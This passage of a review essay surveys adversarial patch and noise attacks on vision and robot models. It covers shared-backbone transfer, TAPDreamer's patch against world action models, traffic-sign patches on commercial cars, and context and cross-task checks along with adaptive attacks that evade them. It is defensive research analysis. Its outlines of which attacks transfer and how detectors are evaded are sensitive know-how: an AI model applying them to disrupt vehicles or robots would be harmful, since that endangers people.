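Here σ is the smallest factor by which the map can scale a change, and ε limits the part of the change that the map doesn't capture. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 2, if the surrogate's features change by 10 units, the target's features must change by at least 3 units. With σ = 0.1, the bound is −1, which doesn't guarantee any change. The paper gives R² but not σ or ε, so the shared structure makes transfer plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Even if the target's features change, the robot may not fail.

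Their other tests support the focus on features. In the "physical" setting, OpenVLA-oft completed 61.50% of jobs under the full attack and 85.75% when they removed the attack's losses on image features. Job success rose only to 62.50% without the loss that draws the model's attention to the patch, and to 63.50% without the loss that makes the patch resemble words such as "pick up" and "left". Each rate comes from 400 attempts, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

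### A patch that shifts features the same way in every job

*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks world action models, a newer kind of robot model that learns to predict how a scene will change as the robot acts. Several of these models use the same public image encoder. The attack requires only that encoder and six images from one job. It searches for a patch that changes the encoder's output as much as possible across the whole image.

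Lu, Jiang and colleagues made one patch for LIBERO and another for RoboTwin, a benchmark with 50 tasks. Each patch covers about 6.5% of the input and stays in one corner. The control was a same-sized patch of random pixels.

| Robot model and benchmark | No patch | Random patch | TAPDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, LIBERO | 97.65% | 81.45% | 0.00% |
| FastWAM, RoboTwin | 90.86% | 79.20% | 0.00% |
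| DreamWAM-uncond, LIBERO | 97.50% | 84.55% | 1.45% |
| DreamWAM-joint, LIBERO | 97.70% | 86.10% | 1.00% |
| Motus, RoboTwin | 86.62% | 82.40% | 10.60% |

To find out why one patch disrupts so many tasks, they subtracted the features of each clean image from those of the same image with the patch. They then compared the direction of this change between tasks, using only positions away from the patch. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

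For TAPDreamer, the median similarity between jobs was 0.971, or an angle of about 14 degrees. The clean features had a similarity of only 0.371, or about 68 degrees, so the encoder represented the scenes quite differently. The random patch is a closer comparison, and its changes had a similarity of 0.603, or about 53 degrees. Even a random patch should produce some similarity, because the same square appears in every image.

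The encoder's attention layer spreads the change in features beyond the patch's area. Less than 1% of the squared change lay outside that area before this layer, compared with 71% after it. The share was 79% in the encoder's final output, compared with 1.3% for the random patch. When Lu, Jiang and colleagues restored the layer's attention weights to their clean values, only about a third of the change remained in both the features and the robot's actions. Restoring the values that the layer combines had almost the same effect. These results are stronger evidence than the similarity scores alone because they show that the spread through attention causes most of the change in behaviour.

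In FastWAM, the patch made the robot less likely to lift, pushed its movements downwards and made the gripper tend to open. These errors disrupt many tasks that involve picking something up, although the attack never specified an action.

The patch's effect depends strongly on its position. When Lu, Jiang and colleagues moved it unchanged to the other three corners, FastWAM completed 93.5% to 95.0% of the LIBERO jobs, about as many as with a random patch. A patch optimised for the new corner reduced success to zero again. In their threat model, the attacker replaces pixels in the model's input, so the patch stays in place. A printed patch would shift in the image whenever the camera moved.

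They also tested the patch on a real robot arm that had to put a banana in a bowl, with 50 attempts per condition. The patch reduced FastWAM's success rate from 92% to 0% and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%. They don't report a success rate for a harmless patch in this trial.

A test of older attacks suggests that the shared encoder matters. Lu, Jiang and colleagues used the method from *When Robots Obey the Patch* to make a patch on a vision-language-action model, then transferred it to FastWAM. FastWAM completed 76.55% of jobs with this patch, only about 5 points below the 81.45% it completed with a random one.

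### What the tasks share, and whether relations matter

The word "task" covers different kinds of change in these studies:

| Attack and target | What changes | What stays the same | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task noise on Florence-2 | Prompt and kind of output | All weights | All four tasks fooled on 15% to 42% of images |
| Noise between CLIP and DenseCLIP | Kind of output and fine-tuned weights | Encoder design and original weights | 9% to 15% of the other model's score lost |
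| OpenVLA patch on π0 | Robot model and job | Kind of output | Job success falls from 92% to 86% |
| TAPDreamer on DreamWAM and Motus | Robot model and job | Kind of output and image encoder | Job success falls to between 1% and 11% |

TAPDreamer's results are the best evidence here that a local patch can damage several models through a shared encoder. But all those models control robots, so the results don't show whether a patch would damage a detector and a depth estimator attached to one encoder. Florence-2 produces different kinds of output, but the attacks on it use faint noise rather than a patch.

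None of these studies measures damage to relations between objects. In Zhao and colleagues' test, an attack counts as successful if the caption names the wrong object, whatever the caption says about that object's relation to others. They suggest that context may explain why some unlikely changes, such as turning vehicles into sports equipment, worked well, but they didn't test this. In Lin and colleagues' tests, confining the noise to the object raised the success rate on all four tasks from 38.5% to 44.3%, so also altering the surroundings didn't help.

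The robot results give no sign that jobs involving relations between objects are easier to disrupt. In Spatial, one of LIBERO's four sets, the jobs depend on where objects stand relative to one another. Under the patch from Lu, Yu and colleagues, OpenVLA-oft still completed 66% of these jobs, compared with 43% in the set that varies the objects. This is only a rough test, since a separately fine-tuned model performed each set.

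Relations between objects can play only a small part in how TAPDreamer works. Its patch affects distant parts of the image, but it shifts their features in nearly the same direction whatever the scene contains.

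## What do the results imply for vision systems in use?

Separate products can share a weakness if their developers built them on the same public backbone. Experiments strongly support this for attacks that add faint noise to a whole image, provided the developers left most of the backbone's weights unchanged. There is much less evidence that one printed patch could defeat several tasks in a product, or that such a patch would cause accidents.

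| Claim | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with the same backbone share a weakness | Strong for full-image perturbations, limited for patches | Full fine-tuning removes most of the effect |
| One patch defeats several tasks in a deployed product | Very weak | Tests on products used noise or covered only one task |
| A patch causes harm in operation | Very weak | Tests on cars recorded the sign display, not the car's driving |

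### Same weights, same design or same data

Two products can share a pretrained backbone, an architecture or much of their training data. If they share a backbone, an attacker can download it and compute how noise will change the features inside both products. Two networks with the same architecture have the same arrangement of layers, but their weights can be very different. Similar training data may make two networks' features similar, but not identical.

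*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 public vision transformer backbones, 14 of them trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained a classification head and a segmentation head for each backbone. They then made full-image noise using one backbone and tested it on the others.

The noise seldom transferred well, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern. Transfer was more likely between different sizes of the same backbone family, but unreliable even there. Sharing an architecture and training data was therefore not enough for this attack to transfer reliably. The same seems true of patches, since in Aggarwal and colleagues' segmentation tests a patch made on PIDNet-S had no measurable effect on the larger PIDNet-M.

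A stronger attack might transfer better than the basic method Pulfer and colleagues used, which had a cap of 8 brightness levels. In tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the best attacks transferred well even from a convolutional network to a transformer, though with a cap of 16 levels.

### One attack on a frozen backbone

The results were very different when two heads used the same backbone. Pulfer and colleagues attached a classification head and a segmentation head to a frozen DINOv2 backbone. Their attack needs only the backbone. It changes the image to reduce the cosine similarity between its features and those of the clean image.

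They first subtract the backbone's average features, because a large component common to all images would otherwise hide the differences between them. For example, the features (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting an average of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

The table compares this attack with attacks on each head, all at the same noise strength. A typical pixel changed by about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels.

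| Attack aimed at | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Classification head | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2 |
| Backbone features for each image region | 0.1% | 11.6 |

The attack on the backbone did almost as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task. Even an attack aimed only at classification cut the segmentation score by about three quarters. Liu, Liang and colleagues found far weaker transfer between CLIP and a detector fine-tuned from it. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that transfer depends heavily on keeping exactly the same weights.

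These losses probably don't come from a general sensitivity to image changes. The same system still classified 94.5% of images correctly after Pulfer and colleagues blurred them, and 95.8% after heavy JPEG compression. But they didn't report a test with random noise of equal strength.

They also attacked the backbones of systems for other tasks:

| Task and backbone | Measure | Clean | Attacked |
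|---|---|---|---|
| Finding photographs of the same building, smallest DINOv2 | mAP, medium difficulty | 67.3 | 1.1 |
| The same task, largest DINOv2 | mAP, medium difficulty | 72.9 | 7.5 |
| Classification from text labels, CLIP | Accuracy | 55.95% | 0.03% |
| Captioning, SigLIP inside PaliGemma | CIDEr | 131.4 | 16.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions, SigLIP inside PaliGemma | Accuracy | 95.9% | 76.0% |
| Other open questions, SigLIP inside PaliGemma | Accuracy | 76.9% | 41.6% |

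PaliGemma is a vision-language model that passes the features from its image encoder, SigLIP, to a language model. The attack did not use the language model or the user's question, but it still made captions and answers worse. Answers to yes-or-no questions probably worsened least because a model can often guess them without processing the image correctly.

Pulfer and colleagues made new noise for each backbone, so the table doesn't show that one altered image defeats every system in it. They also report that the noise works poorly after the image is resized or flipped. A printed patch has to work despite much larger changes in size and angle, so these results can't replace a test with a patch.

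### Fine-tuned copies of a public backbone

Many companies adapt a public backbone to their own data. Pulfer and colleagues tested whether noise made on the public version still worked against the adapted versions. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, keeps the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to some layers, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight. The table shows classification accuracy under the attack on backbone features.

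| Backbone | New head only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA gave almost no protection, while full fine-tuning removed most of the effect, so a customer who asks only whether a supplier has fine-tuned its model would learn little about this risk. However, the test used ten classes that are easy to tell apart, and full fine-tuning might protect less on a task that depends on small differences between classes.

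In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of attackers who know only the public backbone. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 backbone families, using four datasets and four fine-tuning methods, and made about 20,000 comparisons between attacks and targets. Their attack also used full-image noise to push the features away from those of the clean image. They report that it beat a strong attack that sends many queries to the target, and often came close to an attack with full access.

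The success of Arakelyan and colleagues' attack seems to conflict with Pulfer and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning protects models. But fine-tuning changed more of the network in some of Arakelyan and colleagues' models than in others, so the attack could succeed often overall and still fail on many fully fine-tuned models. Arakelyan and colleagues also tested only classification, so their results concern separate products that do the same kind of task.

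Researchers have since applied the same idea to other tasks and models. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports that attacking the structure of CLIP and other vision transformers disrupted classification, captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) extends the threat to public video models.

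*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) attacks models built from SAM, which outlines whatever object a user points to. The paper calls SAM's weaknesses a "single-point risk" and reports a 12.7% improvement over earlier attacks, but that figure doesn't show how much the attack harmed the models.

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets the attacker a harder goal, which is to make the target model give a label the attacker chose rather than just any wrong label. The attacker still has only the public encoder and doesn't know which task the target performs. Like most of this research, the paper assumes noise that people can't see, which excludes visible patches.

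A shared encoder could also help defenders. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims to make one encoder robust in many classification systems without special training for each. If this also worked for other tasks, hardening one encoder could protect many products. Companies that had already fully fine-tuned the old encoder would still have to replace it and repeat their fine-tuning.

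### Four Google services in 2019

The clearest example of one method harming several commercial vision tasks is an old one, from 2019, when Lu and colleagues also tried dispersion reduction, their feature-flattening attack, on Google Cloud Vision. They had no access to Google's models, so they made the noise on VGG-16. The table compares dispersion reduction with MI-FGSM, which attacks a classifier's label, under the same cap of 16 levels.

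| Google service | Measure | Dispersion reduction | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the image | Accuracy | 23% | 41% |
| Object detection | mAP | 32.9 | 42.6 |
| SafeSearch, which flags explicit content | Accuracy | 35% | 62% |
| Text detection | Average precision | 20.9 | 38.2 |

Lu and colleagues treated the outputs on clean images as correct, as in their ImageNet tests, so each score would have been 100 without an attack. The SafeSearch result is the easiest to interpret because all the test images were explicit and the service stopped flagging 65% of them.

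They used only 100 images from each dataset because Google charged for each request. With so few images, the 23% could be off by about 8 points in either direction by chance alone. They again had no random-noise control, but the gap between the two attacks suggests the pattern of the noise mattered.

The test also doesn't show that any single image made all four services fail. The explicit images and the images of text came from different datasets, and Lu and colleagues don't report how often labelling and object detection failed on the same image. The test doesn't show that Google's services shared a backbone either, since noise can transfer between separate networks.

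These figures are for Google's models in 2019 and don't show whether the attack would work on the current service. Pulfer and colleagues tested more recent models, but only ones they could download and run themselves.

The way images reach a system affects which attacks are realistic. A person who uploads a picture controls all its pixels, so full-image noise is a practical threat to services that filter or search uploaded images. The strongest evidence about shared backbones therefore applies more directly to these services than to cars, because an attacker can usually change only the scene in front of a car's camera.

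### Could one patch defeat several tasks in a product?

A patch attack on several tasks in a camera-based product would succeed only if the attacker knew which backbone the product uses and the developer had left most of the backbone's weights unchanged. The printed patch would also have to keep working as its position and size in the image changed.

TAPDreamer is the closest result for models that share a backbone, but all the models it attacked controlled robots, and its patch worked only in the corner it was made for. For models with different kinds of output, the closest result is Liu, Wang and colleagues' vehicle texture, which fooled a detector and a depth model in a simulator. They had access to both models, and the texture covered the whole vehicle.

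A proper test of a product would also need to count the frames in which several tasks fail together, as Zhao, Jiang and colleagues did for the four tasks of Florence-2.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. This result doesn't show whether the same attack works on other cars.

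*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four recent car models from popular brands. The researchers put printed patches on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs to try to hide the signs from the cars. They used each attack method from three earlier studies on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. One car could recognise both kinds of sign and the others only one, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and patch.

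Only two of the 30 combinations worked, and both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The other 28 failed in every run, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original studies reported an average success rate of 51.6% for the same attacks transferred to other models.

These two averages measure different things because the earlier studies mostly counted individual video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. Three runs per combination also give only a rough estimate, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Even so, 84 failures in 90 runs are good evidence that these patches don't work on commercial cars in general.

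Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is part of the explanation. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it had been in view for one second, even when the researchers then hid it for a minute. A patch meant to hide a sign from such a car must therefore work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while a patch meant to make the car report a false sign needs to work only once.

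If f₁ to f_m are the success rates at m such moments, their formulas are in essence:

hiding succeeds = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

false sign succeeds = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each of five moments, a hiding attack that must work at all five succeeds 3.1% of the time, while a false-sign attack that must work at least once succeeds 96.9% of the time. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

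With full access to the detector, a patch from the RP2 attack hid a stop sign in nearly every frame at 20 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its average success rate over all distances was 56.8%, but the formula predicts that it would hide the sign from a car with memory on only 6.6% of approaches.

The formulas assume that success at one moment is independent of success at the next. In practice the patch, the light and the car stay the same during an approach, so successes are probably correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, the hiding attack in the example would succeed 50% of the time instead of 3.1%. Assuming independence therefore probably overstates how much memory protects a car.

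Memory of stop signs also can't explain the differences between the cars, because the car that the patches fooled had this memory and all six patches failed on the only car without it. Differences between the cars' recognition models and the surrogates more likely explain that car's resistance.

The test site's speed limit may have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, the limit in the rooftop car park they used. At that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with about 2 seconds at 30 mph. If a patch hides the sign in 90% of one-second periods, their formula gives a success rate of about 25% at 5 mph and 81% at 30 mph.

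The tests on cars also covered only hiding attacks. For an earlier method called SIB, the study's formulas predict that attacks transferred to other detectors succeed on average 12.4% of the time at hiding a sign and 64.2% of the time at creating a false one. The low success rate on commercial cars is therefore weak evidence about false signs, which memory makes easier to create.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure assumes that one car model represents every car its brand sold, but a brand's models may use different cameras or software.

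### Why a lower mAP doesn't measure danger

Most patch studies use mAP, which can fall even when the detector still responds to every pedestrian. For example, a patch might make a detector draw one box around the top 40% of a person and another around the bottom 40%. Each box has an IoU of 0.4 with the correct box, below the usual threshold of 0.5. The evaluation counts one missed person and two false boxes, although the two boxes together cover 80% of the person.

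*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* argues that a car would still brake in such a case, and proposes a stricter measure. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches the person's true box. The attack succeeds on an image if at least one person in it is hidden.

In the paper's tests of an earlier method, T-SEA, on YOLOv3, the patch that lowered mAP more did not always hide someone in more images. A patch made on YOLOv4 cut mAP to 28.3 and hid someone in 36.0% of images, while one made on Faster R-CNN left mAP at 54.2 but hid someone in 42.3%.

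However, the stricter measure doesn't always give a lower estimate of danger, because it counts images instead of people. If a patch hides each person 10% of the time, independently, an image with seven people counts as a success 52% of the time. With the most effective surrogate, the paper's patches hid at least one person in 59% of images on average across seven driving datasets. In these tests the patch was pasted digitally onto every person, so the results apply to pedestrians who wear it, not to a patch elsewhere in the street.

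Partial boxes can also be harmful. If a box covered only 40% of a person's height, a system that estimates distance from box height would place the person at 25 metres instead of 10, and a car using it might brake too late. The stricter measure also does not count false boxes, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) include plain grey and white patches as controls, which many patch studies lack. They trained an adversarial patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and tested it on a third detector, SSD. On COCO, SSD's mAP was 56.9 with the grey patch, 52.1 with the white one and 32.1 with the adversarial one. The optimised pattern therefore lowered mAP by at least 20 points more than a plain patch did.

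But mAP doesn't measure how many of those objects disappeared from SSD's output. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the damage in their driving simulations to misplaced and false boxes. They show example photographs of the printed patch but give no success rate for it.

Even a correct count of the pedestrians that a patch hides from the detector would not measure harm, because the vehicle may still stop for them. The driver may see them, another sensor may detect them, or the car may have recognised them before the patch took effect. To measure harm, researchers would have to drive a complete vehicle towards a dummy on a closed track and record where it stops with the adversarial patch, with a plain patch of the same size and with no patch.

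## Can context and disagreement between tasks reveal an attack?

Context and disagreement between tasks can both reveal many attacks, but mostly attacks that weren't designed to evade them. If an attack changes an object's label, the new label may not fit the scene. If it fools one task but not another, the two outputs disagree. Attackers who planned for a context check evaded it in most cases. Checks between tasks were harder to evade, but their developers tested them mainly on full-image perturbations meant to do as much damage as possible, not on a patch meant to hide one object.

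### A car in one output but not the other

Suppose a camera image contains one car. A segmentation model marks 4,000 pixels as "car", and a detector draws a box of 80 × 60 pixels around them. Someone then sticks a patch on the car's door. The detector now misses the car, but the segmentation model still marks about 4,000 pixels. A check draws the smallest rectangle around those pixels and looks for a detector box that has the same label and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the rectangle. It finds none and raises an alarm.

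An alarm triggered by disagreement between the detector and the segmentation model doesn't show which one is wrong. The detector may have missed a real car, or the segmentation model may have labelled a picture on a billboard as a car. If the vehicle brakes in both cases, an attacker can stop it just by making the models disagree. If the patch hides the car from both models, neither detects it and there is no alarm.

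### Comparing detection with instance segmentation

Chen and colleagues built a check of this kind for a detector and an instance segmentation model. Two detections match if they have the same label and their IoU exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. If the detector reports N_det objects, the segmentation model reports N_seg, and n of them match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of n/N_det and n/N_seg, which simplifies to

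C = 2n / (N_det + N_seg)

A low score marks an image as a suspected attack. Chen and colleagues tested all 30 pairings of six detectors with five segmentation models on 1,000 driving photographs, using full-image perturbations generated on one model of the pair. They report AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image scores lower than a random clean one. It exceeded 0.85 for every pair and 0.95 for most, and the best pairs reached 0.999. One of the best pairs detected 99.9% of attacked images, but Chen and colleagues don't give the false-alarm rate at the threshold used.

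The score is much less sensitive when an attack hides one object among many. In the one-car example, n is 0 and so is C. If the image contains ten cars and the patch hides one from the detector, C = 2 × 9 / (9 + 10) = 0.95. Clean images averaged 0.91 for one of the tested pairs, so this attacked image would score as more consistent than the average clean one. The noise in the main tests was easier to detect because it also made the detector report many objects that weren't there. An alarm for every unmatched object would catch the missing car, but it would also go off at every ordinary disagreement.

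Chen and colleagues also tried one physical attack. They printed a stop sign with an optimised surface, which is closer to an adversarial texture than to a patch, and drove towards it from 50 metres. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the check logged an attack. The alarm wasn't connected to the car's driving functions. Chen and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the drive.

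### Is a separate backbone for each task safer?

Chen and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer better between similar networks, and their measurements of the damage support this. Noise made using a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered the mAP of the same detector with a ResNet-101 backbone from 30.3 to 7.5. With a Swin transformer as the backbone, mAP fell only from 31.8 to 17.0.

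However, pairs with similar backbones were best for detecting an attack. The noise damaged both models in these pairs but produced different false objects in each, so their outputs rarely matched. Pairs with different backbones also disagreed somewhat more on clean images, which makes an attack harder to distinguish. A designer may therefore have to choose between a second task that keeps working under attack and one that makes the attack easier to detect.

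These tests don't cover two tasks that share one backbone. Chen and colleagues used a separate model for each task, so even backbones of the same design had their own weights. If two heads use the same frozen features, as in Pulfer and colleagues' tests, one attack could remove a car from both outputs, leaving no disagreement to detect.

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested a shared encoder with one head for depth and one for segmentation. A car's outline should appear as edges in the photograph, in the depth map (where the distance jumps) and in the segmentation (where the label changes). The check measures how similar the edges are between each pair of these three images and raises an alarm if at least two pairs fall below a threshold.

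They set the thresholds to give false alarms on 5% of clean images. Noise strength is roughly the typical change in brightness levels. At strength 8, the check detected 71% of PGD attacks on images from the KITTI dataset and 100% on Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. At strength 4, it detected 31% and 85%. The system processes 20 images a second, so a 5% false-alarm rate would average one false alarm a second.

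The check also responds to image damage that isn't an attack. Gaussian noise of strength 8 triggered it on 96% of KITTI images, more often than PGD did. A car may well need to detect poor camera images, but an alarm from this check is weak evidence of an attack.

Most of the detection is also possible with only one task. On Cityscapes, comparing the edges in a depth-only network's output with those in the photograph detected 73% of attacks, averaged over six noise strengths, while the full check detected 75%. Klingner and colleagues didn't test patches. They expect the check to work less well on local changes, and suggest applying it separately to parts of the image.

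### Objects that don't fit the scene

A context check needs only one task. In the standard example, a patch makes a detector label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but the sign stands at a junction with a zebra crossing, where speed-limit signs are rare.

The method in *Connecting the Dots* works inside Faster R-CNN:

1. Take the regions that the detector proposes, and connect each one to all the others and to a node for the whole scene.
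2. Let each region's features be updated by messages from the rest of this graph. Record the original features and the numbers that controlled the update. Together they form the region's context profile.
3. For each object class, train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on normal profiles of that class.
4. At test time, give each region's profile to the auto-encoder for the label the detector chose. If the rebuilt profile differs too much from the original, flag the region.

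The tests included local stickers, pasted digitally onto objects. On COCO, the AUROC for detecting them was 0.989 when the sticker changed a label, 0.968 when it hid an object and 0.989 when it created a false one. A version that used only the region's own features scored 0.972, 0.954 and 0.971, so explicit relations added less than 0.02. Those features already contain some context because the detector's receptive fields are wide.

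Relations helped more when the false-alarm rate had to be low. The table shows the share of 1,000 attacked stop signs that each version flagged.

| False-alarm rate per region | Region features only | With relations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 54% |
| 1% | 64% | 74% |
| 5% | 83% | 89% |
| 10% | 91% | 93% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can affect many clean images, because it applies to each region. If a detector proposes 300 regions in an image and their false alarms are independent, about 26% of clean images (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) would contain at least one false alarm. The true share is probably lower, because regions on the same object tend to produce false alarms together.

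*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same group, treats the scene as a sentence. It divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and turns each detected object into a word made of its label and its cell. The method then hides one word at a time, and a language model trained on such sentences predicts it from the rest. The image's score is the lowest confidence the model assigns to any reported object. The method uses only the detector's output, so it works with any detector.

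They compared it with the auto-encoder method on Faster R-CNN, using full-image perturbations. The table gives AUROC.

| Effect of the attack | Auto-encoders, Pascal VOC | Language model, Pascal VOC | Language model, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Object hidden | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| False object | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The language model did little better than chance at detecting hidden objects on COCO, whose images contain 7.7 objects on average. If a patch hides one of eight pedestrians, the other seven still make a normal street scene. The auto-encoder method does better because it can examine the features in the region where the object was. When a patch hides a pedestrian, a second task that still finds the person is likely to be more useful than knowledge of which objects usually appear together.

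Some false labels also fit the scene. For example, the language model didn't detect an attack that turned a bus into a car. Yin and colleagues argue that mistakes that fit the context tend to be less harmful, since a vehicle should avoid both a bus and a car. This argument is reasonable for that example but doesn't apply to a hidden pedestrian. Yin and colleagues also left out images with only one object, which have no other objects to compare it with.

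### Rules from scene graphs

Yin and colleagues used co-occurrence because they considered scene graph generators too inaccurate, even on clean images. Yang, Kerce and Fekri (2022), in *LOGICDEF*, used named relations anyway, partly because they can be used to explain an alarm. If a patch makes a classifier label a train as a cat, the system can report that the object has doors and is on tracks.

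LOGICDEF mines such rules from the scene graphs of Visual Genome, and adds 297 from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday facts. Each rule has a confidence, which is the share of cases in which it is right. One example, with a confidence of 0.94, is

Airplane(X) ← Has(X, Y) ∧ Engine(Y)

which means that X is an aeroplane if it has some part Y and Y is an engine. To label an object, the system takes the 15 classes whose typical features are closest to the object's, and multiplies the classifier's probability for each by exp(20 × the summed confidence of the rules that support it). For the aeroplane rule, that factor is exp(18.8), or about 146 million. A single satisfied rule can therefore overrule the classifier almost completely, and the classifier's main remaining role is to supply the 15 candidates.

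Yang and colleagues tested local patches covering up to 20% of an object's region. They computed each patch for one object. The classifier chose among 150 classes.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undefended classifier, no patch | 36.1% |
| Patch, classifier trained on attacked images | 15.2% |
| Patch, rules with relations from a scene graph generator | 31.6% |
| Patch, rules with the annotators' relations | 34.9% |

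They describe the last result as 97% of the clean accuracy, but the rules also seem to correct mistakes the classifier makes without any attack. For buildings, accuracy was 80.4% with the patch and the rules, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary classifier on clean images. For cats, it was 59.3%, compared with 77.2%. The main results don't include the undefended classifier under attack or the defended one on clean images, so they can't show how much of the damage the rules repaired or how often the rules make a correct answer wrong.

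The test also left intact the evidence that the rules rely on, because the system received the true boxes of all objects and each patch targeted the label of only one. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks such as DPatch that change the whole scene. An attacker who also made the classifier label the tracks as a road would remove the reason to label the object as a train.

### Attackers who keep the outputs consistent

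*ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), from the same group as *Connecting the Dots*, later broke that paper's defence. It assumed an attacker who knows the detector and the auto-encoders. The attacker first optimises noise that gives an object the wrong label, then searches for a small change to the context profiles that would make the auto-encoders' errors low. Finally, the attacker adjusts the noise to produce those profiles while keeping the wrong label. The noise covered the full image and was capped at 10 brightness levels.

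They set the threshold so that 10% of clean images raised a false alarm. The table gives the share of all attempts that both fooled the detector and passed the check, which is the product of the two rates they report.

| Goal | Ordinary attack, VOC | Adaptive attack, VOC | Ordinary attack, COCO | Adaptive attack, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 19% | 80% | 11% | 73% |
| Hide an object | 30% | 86% | 11% | 69% |
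| Create a false object | 39% | 66% | 15% | 57% |

The attacker didn't need access to the defender's models. When Yin and colleagues optimised the noise using a detector and auto-encoders trained on different images, 87% to 96% of the attacks that fooled the target detector on Pascal VOC also passed the defender's check, about the same as with full access.

In one example, the attack changed a car to a television in the model's output and the car park behind it to a table, which is similar to the helper objects in Cai and colleagues' context-consistent attacks. The attack succeeded less often in images with more objects, probably because the attacker had to keep more of them consistent.

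Confining the noise to the target object is closer to what a patch can do. On Pascal VOC, this reduced the share of attempts that passed both tests to 59% for wrong labels and 33% for false objects. Hiding an object, which seldom requires changes to the rest of the scene, still worked in 79% of attempts.

Checks between tasks did better against adaptive attacks designed to evade them. Chen and colleagues' attacker damaged both models and rewarded similarity between the models' candidate objects. This raised the consistency score to 0.52, compared with 0.34 for an attack that only damaged both models and 0.91 for clean images. Object detection still fell from 29.8 to 1.2 mAP. The check's AUROC fell to 0.95, which Chen and colleagues consider effective.

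A check with an AUROC of 0.95 can still miss many attacks. If the scores of clean and attacked images both followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 75% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50% at a rate of 1%. The real curves may have other shapes, so the detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold would have been more informative.

Klingner and colleagues added a term to their attacker's objective that rewards matching edges. On KITTI at strength 8, the check detected 74% of attacks on both tasks without this term and 76% to 77% with it. They conclude that even an attacker with full knowledge can't evade the check, but they tried only two weights for the term. Their attacker also tried to make both outputs as wrong as possible, which is hard to reconcile with making their edges match.

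Neither study tried to make one car disappear from both outputs, which would be more dangerous. In the ten-car image, both models would report the same nine cars, and Chen and colleagues' score would be a perfect 1. The edge check computes its score over the whole image, so one small car would affect only a small part of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues showed in simulation, using a vehicle texture, that joint training can push both detection and segmentation towards missing a car.

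| Defence | Adaptive attacker tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection against segmentation (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | AUROC falls to 0.95 |
| Edges in image, depth and segmentation (Klingner and colleagues) | Yes | Detection rate doesn't fall |
| Auto-encoders for context (*Connecting the Dots*) | Yes, in *ADC* | 76% to 96% of attacks that fool the detector pass |
| Language model over detected objects (Yin and colleagues) | No | Not measured |
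| Rules from scene graphs (Yang and colleagues) | No | Not measured |

All the adaptive attacks in the table perturbed the full image, so the results don't show whether evasion would be easier or harder with a patch.

### Scenes that are merely unusual

A real sofa on a motorway is out of context, and a driver needs to know about it. A context check can't easily distinguish it from a false sofa that an attacker created, because a sofa is unlikely among cars and lorries in either case. Yin and colleagues acknowledge in *ADC* that unfamiliar data can also set off such checks. If the vehicle responds by discarding the detection of a real sofa, the defence could cause a collision.

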